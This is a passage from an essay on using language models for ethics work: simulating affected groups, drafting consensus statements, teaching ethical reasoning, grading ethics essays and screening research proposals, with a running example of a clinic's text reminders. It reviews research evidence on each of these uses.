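Sorensen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on GPT-4's lists. It generates 100 candidate items, then removes irrelevant and repetitive ones. Raters preferred lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's in 58% of comparisons. To check whether Kaleido would contrive arguments, the researchers wrote ten situations that they thought nobody could reasonably defend and ten that they thought nobody could reasonably oppose. Kaleido produced no defence of the first ten and no objection to the others.

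Kaleido can also turn its list into a verdict by adding up, for all the items,

relevance × support

where support is positive if the item favours the action and negative if it opposes it. On two collections of human moral judgments, this was over 25 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. On two others, it was less than two points better. A good list of values therefore doesn't guarantee a good verdict. The calculation was more useful as a warning, because strongly conflicting values tended to mark the situations that people found ambiguous or controversial.

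In ordinary moral advice, models mention a much narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers reworded the dilemmas and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini did not recognise as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they asked ten models for a judgment and a reason as many times as they had human judgments, about 32 on average. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same, so the models mostly repeated values that many people mention and left out those that fewer people mention. Inclusivity, convenience and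 communication were among the values that people raised relatively more often.

Russo and colleagues also compared the percentage of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the percentage of a model's answers that were "acceptable". If these are 55% and 89%, the gap is 34 points. GPT models had a gap of about this size on the most evenly divided dilemmas, but the models' gap was much smaller where nearly everyone agreed.

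The narrow range becomes a problem when someone treats a model's answers as a sample of what people think. It is not necessarily a fault in any one answer, since a single human adviser would not reproduce the views of 32 strangers either. Giving the models an age and gender to imitate did not improve on the best ordinary GPT models. Prompting them with values that people often raise on the topic worked better and improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%. So the manager will probably learn more by asking what someone who cares most about convenience would say than by asking for the opinion of a 45-year-old man.

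### Speaking as a member of a group

A model that speaks as a member of a social group may sound like an outsider imitating one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Online text seldom states who wrote it. When the words "a blind person" appear, the author is often sighted, and a model learns from that text. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

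They tested this with 3,200 Americans and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. People from 16 demographic groups answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member of the group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to compare each model's imitation of a group with both sets of answers. When asked what it is like to have impaired vision in America, the models gave answers detectably closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Identity made little difference in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

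The models also made the members of each group too alike. For nearly every group and measure, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from people. When speaking as non-binary people, the models often complained that others ignored their pronouns, but they missed some participants' point that non-binary people don't all use the same pronouns. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's word choice made its answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's.

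Some changes to the prompt helped. Using names common among Black Americans instead of the labels "Black man" and "Black woman" generally produced answers closer to those of Black participants. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of reactions, personas based on details such as pets and favourite meals worked at least as well as those based on race or gender on most of the models. The clinic's manager likewise described a patient's circumstances (a phone shared with her husband) and left out the patient's ethnicity.

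### Simulated people compared with real ones

Newer models still represent groups poorly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight questions based on national surveys to 640 Korean personas, each with a demographic profile and a short life story. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol played the personas, the share of personas choosing an option differed from the share of real respondents in the same demographic group by an average of 29 percentage points. Essentially all the personas preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents.

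The personas were no better than chance at showing which of two real groups supported an option more. They matched the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Two personas of the same sex, age, education and region also gave the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people matched in the same way. Personas with only demographic details did about as well as those with life stories. All six models in the study had similar problems, although the researchers had switched off extended reasoning, which might have affected the results.

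Jang and colleagues then had the personas debate in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% changed sides over three rounds. Little of this seems to be due to persuasion, because in five of the six models the groups reached nearly the same final positions when each persona could see only its own earlier statements.

Researchers also tested language models against a real public debate. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the arguments and 59.2% after three days of discussion. The researchers used records of the first survey to build 498 simulated members. Initial support among these simulated members ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and after the simulated debate a majority opposed resuming in all six models. The real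 discussion was much richer, with experts and moderators, but that does not explain why the models got the initial opinions wrong.

Simulated groups also agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), they reached consensus far more often than the human groups they imitated. Using different models for different positions may help. In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), this reduced the concentration of first choices on a single option by 25 percentage points in a debate about child welfare and by 23 in one about housing.

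Even detailed information about a person may not let a model predict their answers accurately. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave models each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. The models' answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the participant's own. Models may also struggle to predict an individual patient's wishes.

### Whether talking to a simulated opponent helps

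An inaccurate simulation can still improve someone's understanding if their beliefs are even less accurate. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. In one, 500 participants estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly shopping. They then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played such a person, and estimated again. On a five-point scale, the new estimates were 0.39 points closer to the truth.

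The simulated partisans were more extreme than the real ones. The simulated Republican scored 3.08 for environmental concern, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. Democrats had imagined Republicans as even less concerned, so the conversation moved their estimates in the right direction. Republicans' estimates of Democrats were already fairly accurate and improved less. The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

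The conversations also made people feel warmer towards the other party. In a controlled experiment, Democrats who had talked to a simulated Republican rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. In another, participants chose between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and spending the time contemplating their own death. Of those who had talked to a simulated opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. In the last experiment, the difference in warmth between the groups fell from almost ten points immediately afterwards to about one point a week later. The planned analysis could not distinguish that one point from zero, though another analysis found a small lasting effect.

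For ethics work, accuracy matters more than warmth, because someone can feel friendlier towards a group without knowing any better what its members would object to. Lira Luttges and colleagues could show that accuracy had improved because they had real partisans' answers to compare against. The manager has no such answers from her patients, so she can't make the same check. If she already understands them better than the model does, the conversation could make her less accurate.

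Who argues for which side may also matter. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own position against a model's objections softened their views more than people who wrote an essay alone. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations for opinions on the issue and 0.33 for feelings towards opponents. Other participants had to argue against their own position while the model defended it. They seemed less willing to reconsider, apparently because the model made a good case for what they already believed. This suggests the manager should have the model argue for naming the clinic while she defends leaving the name out. If she changes her mind, she still has to check the facts behind the argument.

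### Drafting a statement for a divided group

Members of an ethics committee may disagree and still need to agree on a text. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built for this kind of problem, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*:

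1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these rankings as votes and selects the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank the selected drafts and criticise the winner.
6. The system revises the statement, and the members vote again.

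The predicted election in steps 3 and 4 uses the Schulze method, which picks the draft that would beat every other draft in a head-to-head vote, if there is one.

The study involved 5,734 people in Britain. In each of 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, with the chance of a bonus if the group preferred it. The groups chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. People also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms a skilled mediator.

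The discussions also brought people closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages for and against a position, so a 3–2 split in a group of five scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. Agreement did not rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when their statements won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI system.

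Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the Habermas Machine's first statements, which matched the minority's average share of a group (29%), and a weight of 0.36 in the revised ones. People's opinions still moved towards the majority overall. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions moved in a consistent direction on about five of nine questions. For instance, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a factual mistake.

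Someone who pastes five opinions into a chatbot and asks for a compromise leaves out much of this procedure. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the predicted election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements, and adds that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. Ordinary summaries protect minority views less. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising opinions from 3,000 Americans and found that they systematically under-represented minority positions. However, an automated judge scored these summaries, and its ratings only moderately matched people's.

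Even light editing can change the meaning of what people wrote. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Google's Gemma-3-12B improved the wording of social media posts but also made them more favourable to their topic, except when the topic was atheism. Models shifted posts like this even when told to keep the meaning. Each committee member should therefore check how the draft expresses their own view before judging the draft as a whole.

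Some critics object to aiming for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, in which people reason together freely. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. This is a good answer if the group's members know they may ask for such a statement. A research ethics committee divided over the risk to children may serve the researcher better by explaining its disagreement than by finding wording both sides can accept.

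### Simulated views and consultation

Given this evidence, a reasonable compromise is to use simulated views to produce questions for real people, without counting the simulation as consultation. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly accepts that personas can help policymakers find affected groups and anticipate objections, but calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". Jang and colleagues also suggest using simulated debates to bring out arguments.

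Better models would not remove the need for consultation. Even if a model could predict every patient's answer to the clinic's question, none of the patients could have questioned the clinic's reasons, proposed an alternative or changed their mind after hearing more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* makes a related point about simulated individuals, who have no opportunity to correct a model that gets them wrong.

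Habermolt, a public platform, is meant to provide that opportunity. A user's AI agent interviews them, then takes part in discussions while they are away, and the user can edit or withdraw anything it submits. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found that agents working only from stored information wrote opinions that were more alike than those of agents that had interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions based only on stored information began with the same phrase. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that even on this platform, an agent should ask its user about the topic before writing an opinion.

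Having a model speak for people who are present can also go badly. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared a model that offered its own counterarguments with one that anonymously passed on dissenting members' messages. Dissenters were more satisfied with the first. Those who used the second felt marginalised when the group seemed to ignore their points. A junior nurse on a committee may therefore be better served by a model that raises objections itself, which makes it easier for her to add her own.

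The main objection to the compromise is that often nobody would be consulted anyway. A manager who has to finish a form by Friday will not organise a focus group, and a simulated patient who makes her think about husbands at the reception desk is better than nothing. This justifies using the simulation, but not treating the result as the patients' opinion, since the manager can't tell which of the model's suggestions are true of them. A quick simulation may also make real consultation seem unnecessary where it would otherwise have happened.

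A consultation can also be small. If one patient in ten would have a problem with the form, asking ten gives a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A patient with the problem may not mention it in a waiting room, especially if her partner is there, so the manager could also call a local domestic violence service.

The compromise also has a weakness, because the model's ideas may determine what people get asked. Jang and colleagues had data on real people's opinions but not on their arguments, so they could not test whether simulated debates bring out the concerns people actually have. The manager can reduce this risk by asking patients an open question, such as "Could a text from us cause you any trouble?", before raising the model's points. If she has no time to ask patients, the clinic should record that and list the model's suggestions as unchecked. A colleague who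 later has to answer a complaint will then know that the clinic never asked patients about the form.

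## Teaching and practising ethical reasoning

When the clinic's manager asks a model about her form, she wants a better form, but a student nurse who asks about the same form needs to get better at noticing ethical problems herself, because her next case may come up while she is talking to a patient. These aims can conflict, since a model that lists the considerations improves today's answer but gives the student less practice at finding them. The best measure of a teaching method is therefore what students can do afterwards without the model. The Farsight experiment measured this and found that people who had used the tool identified more harms unaided. Few studies of ethics teaching have measured it.

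### Five ways to use a model in class

A lecturer who teaches student nurses with the clinic's original draft, the reminder that gives the clinic's name, could ask a model for more practice cases that each change one fact: the patient is 15, the number belongs to a work phone, or the patient reads no English. The students list the issues and decide what to do without the model, then discuss why their answers changed between versions. *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education*, a review of studies, describes generated cases about uninsured migrant workers and patients who are fasting for religious reasons. Such cases are quick to make and expose no real patient, but *Leveraging generative AI to simulate mental healthcare access and utilization* warns that they are more predictable and less emotionally subtle than real ones and may misrepresent people. If the model gets the law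 on consent wrong, the whole class will reason from a false premise, which the lecturer can prevent by reading each case first. She should also check that the case doesn't state the moral problem, or the students won't practise noticing it.

Students can also criticise a model's analysis. *Generative AI Use in a Business Ethics Course Assignment* describes an assignment in which students answered a question themselves, put it to a model of their choice, compared the two answers and graded the model's. Most found the model's answers very general. Answering first matters because students who have already read the model's answer can't find out what they would have noticed on their own. Students can learn from the model's errors in this format, provided that somebody finds them.

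Socratic questioning, named after the Greek philosopher who examined people's beliefs by asking about them, withholds the answer. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, built a chatbot called MAIKE that works like this:

1. The student writes a short argumentative essay and submits it.
2. The system looks for weak points in the argument, without showing its assessment to the student.
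3. It generates eight questions about them and picks one.
4. It asks follow-up questions while the student explains and tests her reasoning.
5. It helps her plan a change to the essay, but she has to write it.
6. When she resubmits, it compares the versions and starts again.

If a student nurse wrote that removing the clinic's name would protect patients, a good question would be what someone who picked up the patient's phone could still learn. She would have to work out for herself that they could learn the date and time of an appointment. A badly chosen question wastes her time, and her argument is left with a gap if a necessary question isn't asked. MAIKE also doesn't check facts, so a student can reason carefully from a false claim.

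A model may also give students answers it was meant to withhold. In a trial reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), one instructor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but it still answered the discussion questions. Some users would prefer to be given the answer. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried two chatbots for improving their teaching. They more often credited the Socratic one with helping them learn, but one newcomer to teaching just wanted the solution.

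In another format, the student commits to a position and the model argues against it. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put groups of three students into a discussion with three characters played by GPT-4o. One character cared most about people who might be left out, one about duties and worst cases, and one about what was practical. Together they identified the people a memory-recording contact lens would affect, wrote reviews from those people's positions, named problems and proposed solutions. One student began looking for solutions that the first character would accept.

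The characters' main fault was agreeing too much. They rarely objected unless a student said something extreme, such as that engineers need not care about ethics. This is a serious fault in this format because a student may think a weak argument is strong if no one challenges it. The lecturer can ask the model for its best objection before the student replies, and have a classmate judge whether the reply answers the objection.

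The last format is feedback on drafts. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year computing course in Auckland that made students write a complete draft before using a model. They had to confirm that the draft identified at least two affected parties, included a counterargument and flagged claims that needed evidence. They then asked a model to refine the draft, rejected any suggestion that changed their argument, and wrote a reflection comparing the draft with the final essay. Students who did not submit the draft got no marks.

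Over 80% of the students who used a model said they had rejected or changed some of its suggestions, most often to protect their own ideas or style. A harmful suggestion can look like an improvement in style. For example, changing "the clinic must ask patients" to "the clinic may wish to ask patients" makes the sentence sound more polite but removes the duty. Students may also ignore good feedback. Favero and colleagues cite records of more than 14,000 students, about half of whom revised nothing after getting feedback from an AI system.

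### Whether a model's mistakes make good teaching material

Teachers sometimes treat a model's mistakes as an advantage because students must think to correct them. *A Personal Reflection on Teaching Ethics with AI* describes exercises in which accounting students evaluated a model's answers to dilemmas. The instructor believes the exercises improved the students' critical thinking, but did not measure it. The idea works only if the students or the teacher can detect the mistakes, since otherwise students learn something false that the model has stated confidently.

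The Auckland students caught some of the model's errors. Among those who explained why they had rejected or changed a suggestion, 13% on the first essay and 10% on the second mentioned factual errors, and around a tenth mentioned problems with references, such as invented ones. One student reported that the model had wrongly called a source incorrect. A library search can confirm errors like these. Shakil and colleagues did not count the errors that students accepted, so the percentages do not show how good the students were at finding errors.

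Omissions are harder to detect, and models do leave out important considerations, especially when a case contains a lot of irrelevant detail. A student who has not thought of the violent partner will not notice that the model's analysis leaves him out. She may still notice that the analysis is vague, as the business students did, because vagueness is much easier to spot.

A student may learn nothing even from a mistake she detects. One of Seo and colleagues' characters, a social welfare student, suggested putting an LED into a contact lens. An engineering student thought this made no sense and trusted the character less. The engineering student said they would probably have explained why the idea could not work if a human welfare student had suggested it. Giving that explanation would have been the useful part of the exercise.

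The lecturer can avoid much of this by choosing a flawed analysis and finding its errors herself before class. Suppose it contains five, including the claim that leaving out the clinic's name removes the risk to patients. The students search for errors and write down why each one matters. If they find three, the lecturer can explain the other two, which they would otherwise have accepted. She should sometimes hand out a sound analysis too, or students will learn to object to everything. As models improve, she may have to write the flawed analysis herself. That would work just as well, which suggests that the benefit comes more from her knowledge of the errors than from the model.

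### What students can do afterwards without the model

A mathematics experiment shows that the work students produce with a model's help can be a misleading measure of their learning. Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes and four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, one with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and one with a tutor that had guardrails. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that the tutor drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

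Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with neither tool, and pupils with the guarded tutor solved 127% more. All the pupils then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that, compared with pupils who had practised without AI, the chatbot's users scored 17% worse and the tutor's users scored about the same.

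The warning about ready answers probably applies to ethics too. A student nurse who asks whether the reminder is acceptable and copies the verdict has skipped the work, just as a pupil does by copying a solution. The size of the loss may well differ, since the experiment covered four sessions with a model from 2023. The result for the guarded tutor applies less well. A teacher can write a mathematics hint that leaves most of the problem unsolved, but in ethics the main skill is often noticing the issue, and a hint such as "think about who else might see the phone" gives the issue away. Ethics students may also never take a test like the one that showed what the pupils had not learned.

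Li and colleagues' trial had a more favourable result. It covered 7,200 students in 55 university classes, whose instructors designed their own AI tools. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, then compared how much the two groups' exam scores had changed from earlier years. Students could not use AI in the exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the analysis counted students and by 0.26 when it counted classes, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd or 60th percentile respectively. The 95% interval for the larger estimate is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

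This need not contradict the Turkish result, because most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. But the courses covered subjects such as statistics and supply chains, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Eight classes had students question simulated people or organisations, which resembles some ethics teaching, but nobody knows whether those sessions contributed to the gain.

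The studies closer to ethics are much weaker. Besides the three already described, *Integrating large language models into medical undergraduate laboratory course* (Wang, 2026) followed Chinese medical students who could use one of four models during a practical class on sperm cells.

| Study | Students | Compared with | Main result | Ethical skill tested without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
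| Favero and colleagues | 65 secondary pupils | Pupils randomly given a general educational chatbot | About 40% of all pupils improved their essays; MAIKE's users discussed ideas more | No |
| Seo and colleagues | 45 science and engineering undergraduates | Their own answers before the session | Self-rated ethical sensitivity rose | No |
| Shakil and colleagues | 343 computing students in the 2026 analysis | Classmates who did not use AI | No detectable difference in essay marks | No |
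| Wang | 86 medical students | Classmates who chose not to use a model | Users were more satisfied and got higher laboratory marks | No |

Wang's students chose their own groups, and only 14 chose not to use a model. Those 14 may already have been less interested in the course. The laboratory reports had sections on aims, materials, procedures, observations and precautions, so a high mark is only weak evidence of ethical reasoning.

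Seo and colleagues found large increases in awareness of ethical issues (1.43 standard deviations) and reasoning about consequences (1.28). But the students rated themselves, on items such as knowing that product design can disadvantage some groups, right after spending an hour on that subject. Three students talking to each other without a model might have reported the same change.

The Auckland essays show no large benefit or harm from using AI. In 2026, students who used it averaged 14.8 out of 16 and those who didn't averaged 14.5, which left little room for improvement. Among the users, 91% had asked for help with grammar and style. Every student also drafted both essays without AI. These drafts are more useful evidence, but the markers did not score them. Scoring them would show whether students' unaided work improved between the first essay and the second, but showing why would also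 require a group without the AI step.

Both groups in Favero and colleagues' comparison had a chatbot that was told not to write their essays, so the comparison cannot show whether MAIKE is better than no AI. Pupils who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions tended to gain more, but this may be because abler pupils are more likely to do both. Favero and colleagues also cite an experiment by Namaziandost and Teng in which a Socratic system produced larger gains in critical thinking than a generic chatbot or no AI.

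*Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education* combines earlier trials and reports a gain of 0.50 standard deviations in ethical awareness and decision-making. That figure comes from two studies, and the review covers AI technology in general, so it is weak evidence for any particular use of a language model.

### Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant

Philosophers proposed an AI system for Socratic conversation before chatbots could hold one well. Some people had suggested using biotechnology for moral enhancement, which means making people morally better. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) considered that dangerous and argued that AI would be a better means, provided it took the right form.

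Some proposed systems would learn a user's values and recommend the action that fits them best. The objection, explained in an interview in Nautilus, is that such a system will not improve the user's own ability to decide. The Socratic assistant would instead use dialogue to help people examine moral questions and improve their judgments. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) bases the argument on autonomy, claiming that AI could be more effective than human teaching only if it strengthens people's ability to decide for themselves after reflection. A system that directly steers behaviour might produce better actions, but it disregards that ability.

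Some evidence supports distrusting systems that give advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. If people had been weighing the arguments, removing them should have made a difference. Adding an argument to advice may therefore not be enough to make people reflect.

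Questions can steer people too. "Wouldn't a frightened patient feel betrayed?" is advice phrased as a question, and a system that asks only about privacy will lead a student to overlook the patients who miss their treatment. This is not a reason to reject the proposal, since human teachers also choose their questions. But a Socratic assistant has to ask about considerations on several sides, and someone has to check that it does.

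A more practical difficulty is that most users who want a moral judgment ask a model to supply it, and a student who is tired of the assistant's questions can open another chatbot. The assistant therefore seems better suited to a course, where a teacher can require the conversation, than to private use. It would also be a poor choice for a nurse who has ten minutes to decide whether to call a patient's home and needs the relevant rule or a colleague's opinion.

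### Vallor's argument about moral deskilling

Vallor (2015) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology could affect moral skills much as it affected the skills of machinists, whose practical knowledge lost its economic value when machines took over their work, and that people could lose them. People need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character, so losing them would do more damage than losing a trade. Vallor's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, similarly expects people to lose moral skill through lack of practice when AI systems make decisions for them, unless they make an effort to keep it.

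Vallor argues that technology could instead restore moral skills or develop new ones, but she wrote that market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way, so the outcome called for close attention and perhaps intervention. The teaching formats above could be such an intervention, because a chatbot that makes students defend their views gives them practice they would miss if it drafted their answers.

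Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. Suppose the clinic's staff meet every month to discuss difficult cases, and the manager cancels the meetings because a model can now write the analysis. Each nurse may judge as well as before, but the clinic has lost the meetings where a receptionist could mention the shared phones. More practice for individual nurses would not replace those discussions. The two accounts are compatible, though, since the meetings were also where new nurses learned to discuss a case.

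People still need moral judgment to check a model's recommendation and explain a decision. In this respect, moral judgment differs from some manual skills, which nobody needs once a machine has taken them over.

There is still little evidence that language models cause moral deskilling. The pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study failed to learn something new; they didn't lose an ability they already had. An experienced reviewer who stops paying attention is a different case, because she may still have the skill. To test Vallor's worry directly, researchers would have to follow nurses who do and don't use a model for ethical questions, then give both groups unfamiliar cases without it some years later.

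### Grading ethics essays

Grading with language models needs better evidence than the other uses because a wrong mark goes on a student's record, whereas she can ignore a bad comment on a draft. Most of the existing evidence on grading is discouraging.

Gray and Fragoso-Diaz (2026), in *Adoption of Large Language Model for Improving Grading Timing*, had ChatGPT 5.2 mark 69 papers by engineering students on dilemmas such as harassment and nepotism at work. The model had a five-level rubric and example papers for each level. Two instructors had marked the papers separately and then agreed on a mark for each. The model gave the agreed mark to 29 papers, a lower mark to 38 and a higher mark to two. This is 42% agreement, compared with about 30% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.17. Of the 30 papers the instructors rated excellent, the model rated six excellent, 12 good and 12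 fair. It rated as fair the one paper the instructors had failed for not answering the question.

The model may have been right about some of these papers. The instructors put 63 of the 69 in the top two levels, and Gray and Fragoso-Diaz acknowledge that fatigue or lack of time may have affected the instructors' grading. But a student's mark would have depended heavily on whether the model or an instructor graded the paper.

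A model's instructions can affect how closely its scores match those of human raters. In *Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, Wang, Hathcoat and colleagues (2026) had Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5, score 100 essays about dilemmas that students had faced. Trained staff had already scored the essays for how well students identified the issue, analysed it and weighed the considerations. Copilot matched the staff least well when it had only the rubric and the rating instructions, and best when it had to check its first score against the rubric and correct any inconsistency. On some criteria, its agreement with the staff then approached the agreement between human raters. Wang and colleagues give no figures to show how close it came, and they advise against replacing human raters.

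The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a larger study, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities, which sort marks into five bands. The models chose the same band as the human examiners for about 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. They gave middling marks too often, so they undervalued the best work and overvalued the weakest. This probably explains the differences between universities, because middling marks are right more often where most essays deserve them.

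The models gave much the same marks when they repeated the task, and they agreed with each other more than with the examiners. They also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. This bias would be especially harmful in ethics, because a student who writes one plain paragraph about the partner who might read the message shows more moral sensitivity than one who writes three elegant pages on confidentiality without mentioning him.

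Averages can hide such problems. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) announces research in which overall AI marks were, on average, fairly close to human ones. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that the same research found considerable differences on individual criteria. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) also found weak agreement between human marks and those of GPT and Llama models without special training. Law may be an exception, as Leiter Reports' *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025) points to a study with that result. A model that marks one kind of assessment badly may therefore do well on another.

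For now, the lecturer should mark each essay herself before she sees the model's mark. If the two marks are far apart, she can then send the essay to a second human marker, as the Cambridge researchers also suggest. If she looks at the model's mark first, it may pull her own towards the middle and shrink the gap that should have prompted a second look. Marking first saves her little time on the marks, but a model can still help her draft comments. When the Cambridge researchers kept the models' feedback to a normal length, staff and students found it hard to tell from human feedback. But many students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work, so the lecturer should tell them which parts of the assessment a model helped with.

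## Screening research proposals and routine ethics questions

Screening means sorting many cases into those that get closer human attention and those that do not. The worst errors are missed problems in the second group, because nobody is looking for them there. A lecturer who distrusts a model's mark can reread the essay, but a committee may never read a research proposal that a model has set aside.

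### What a research ethics committee does

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether naming the sexual health clinic in its reminders affects attendance. She plans to send half the patients a reminder that names the clinic and half one that doesn't, then compare attendance. This is research on people, so a committee has to approve it first. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the committee checks that a study complies with the law, that its design is sound, that the expected benefits justify the risks, and that people can make an informed and free choice about taking part. The committee can approve the study, ask for changes or turn it down.

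An American IRB sends some studies to the full board, gives others a quicker "expedited" review and classes the lowest-risk ones as "exempt". Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that IRBs apply these categories inconsistently, so that one study gets a full review while a very similar one is exempt. They also describe long delays, which they blame on short staffing, incomplete applications and the lack of a searchable record of past decisions. Seah told Kusterbeck that some American IRB offices consist of one person (*Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, 2025).

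### Five uses, ordered by what follows a wrong "clear"

A language model could help such an office in at least five ways. The table shows what would happen in the reminder study if the model wrongly reported no problems.

| Use | What the model overlooks | What happens next | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking completeness | The consent form is missing | The office forwards an incomplete file | The first reviewer who looks for the form |
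| Comparing documents | The protocol lets patients refuse texts, but the information sheet does not mention this | The committee gets contradictory documents | A reviewer who reads both |
| Flagging issues | Some patients share a phone with a violent partner | The committee gets a list without this issue | Members who read the whole proposal |
| Routing | The same danger | The study gets a lighter review | One reviewer, or nobody if the study is exempt |
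| Clearing | The same danger | The study starts | Nobody, until a message reaches the wrong person |

The model makes the same mistake in the last three rows, but a whole committee can still protect the patients in the first of them, one reader can in the second, and nobody can in the third. A use is low stakes if someone else will still look for the problem after a wrong "clear" and before it can hurt anyone. This is the fourth error-tolerance test, and it matters most for screening.

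A task that looks administrative can still have high stakes. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at an American research institute, told Kusterbeck that intake classification and completeness checks are both low-risk, high-reward uses of AI. This is right for completeness checks, but it is right for classification only if someone who has read the proposal confirms the category, because a study wrongly classed as exempt never reaches the people who would have objected to it.

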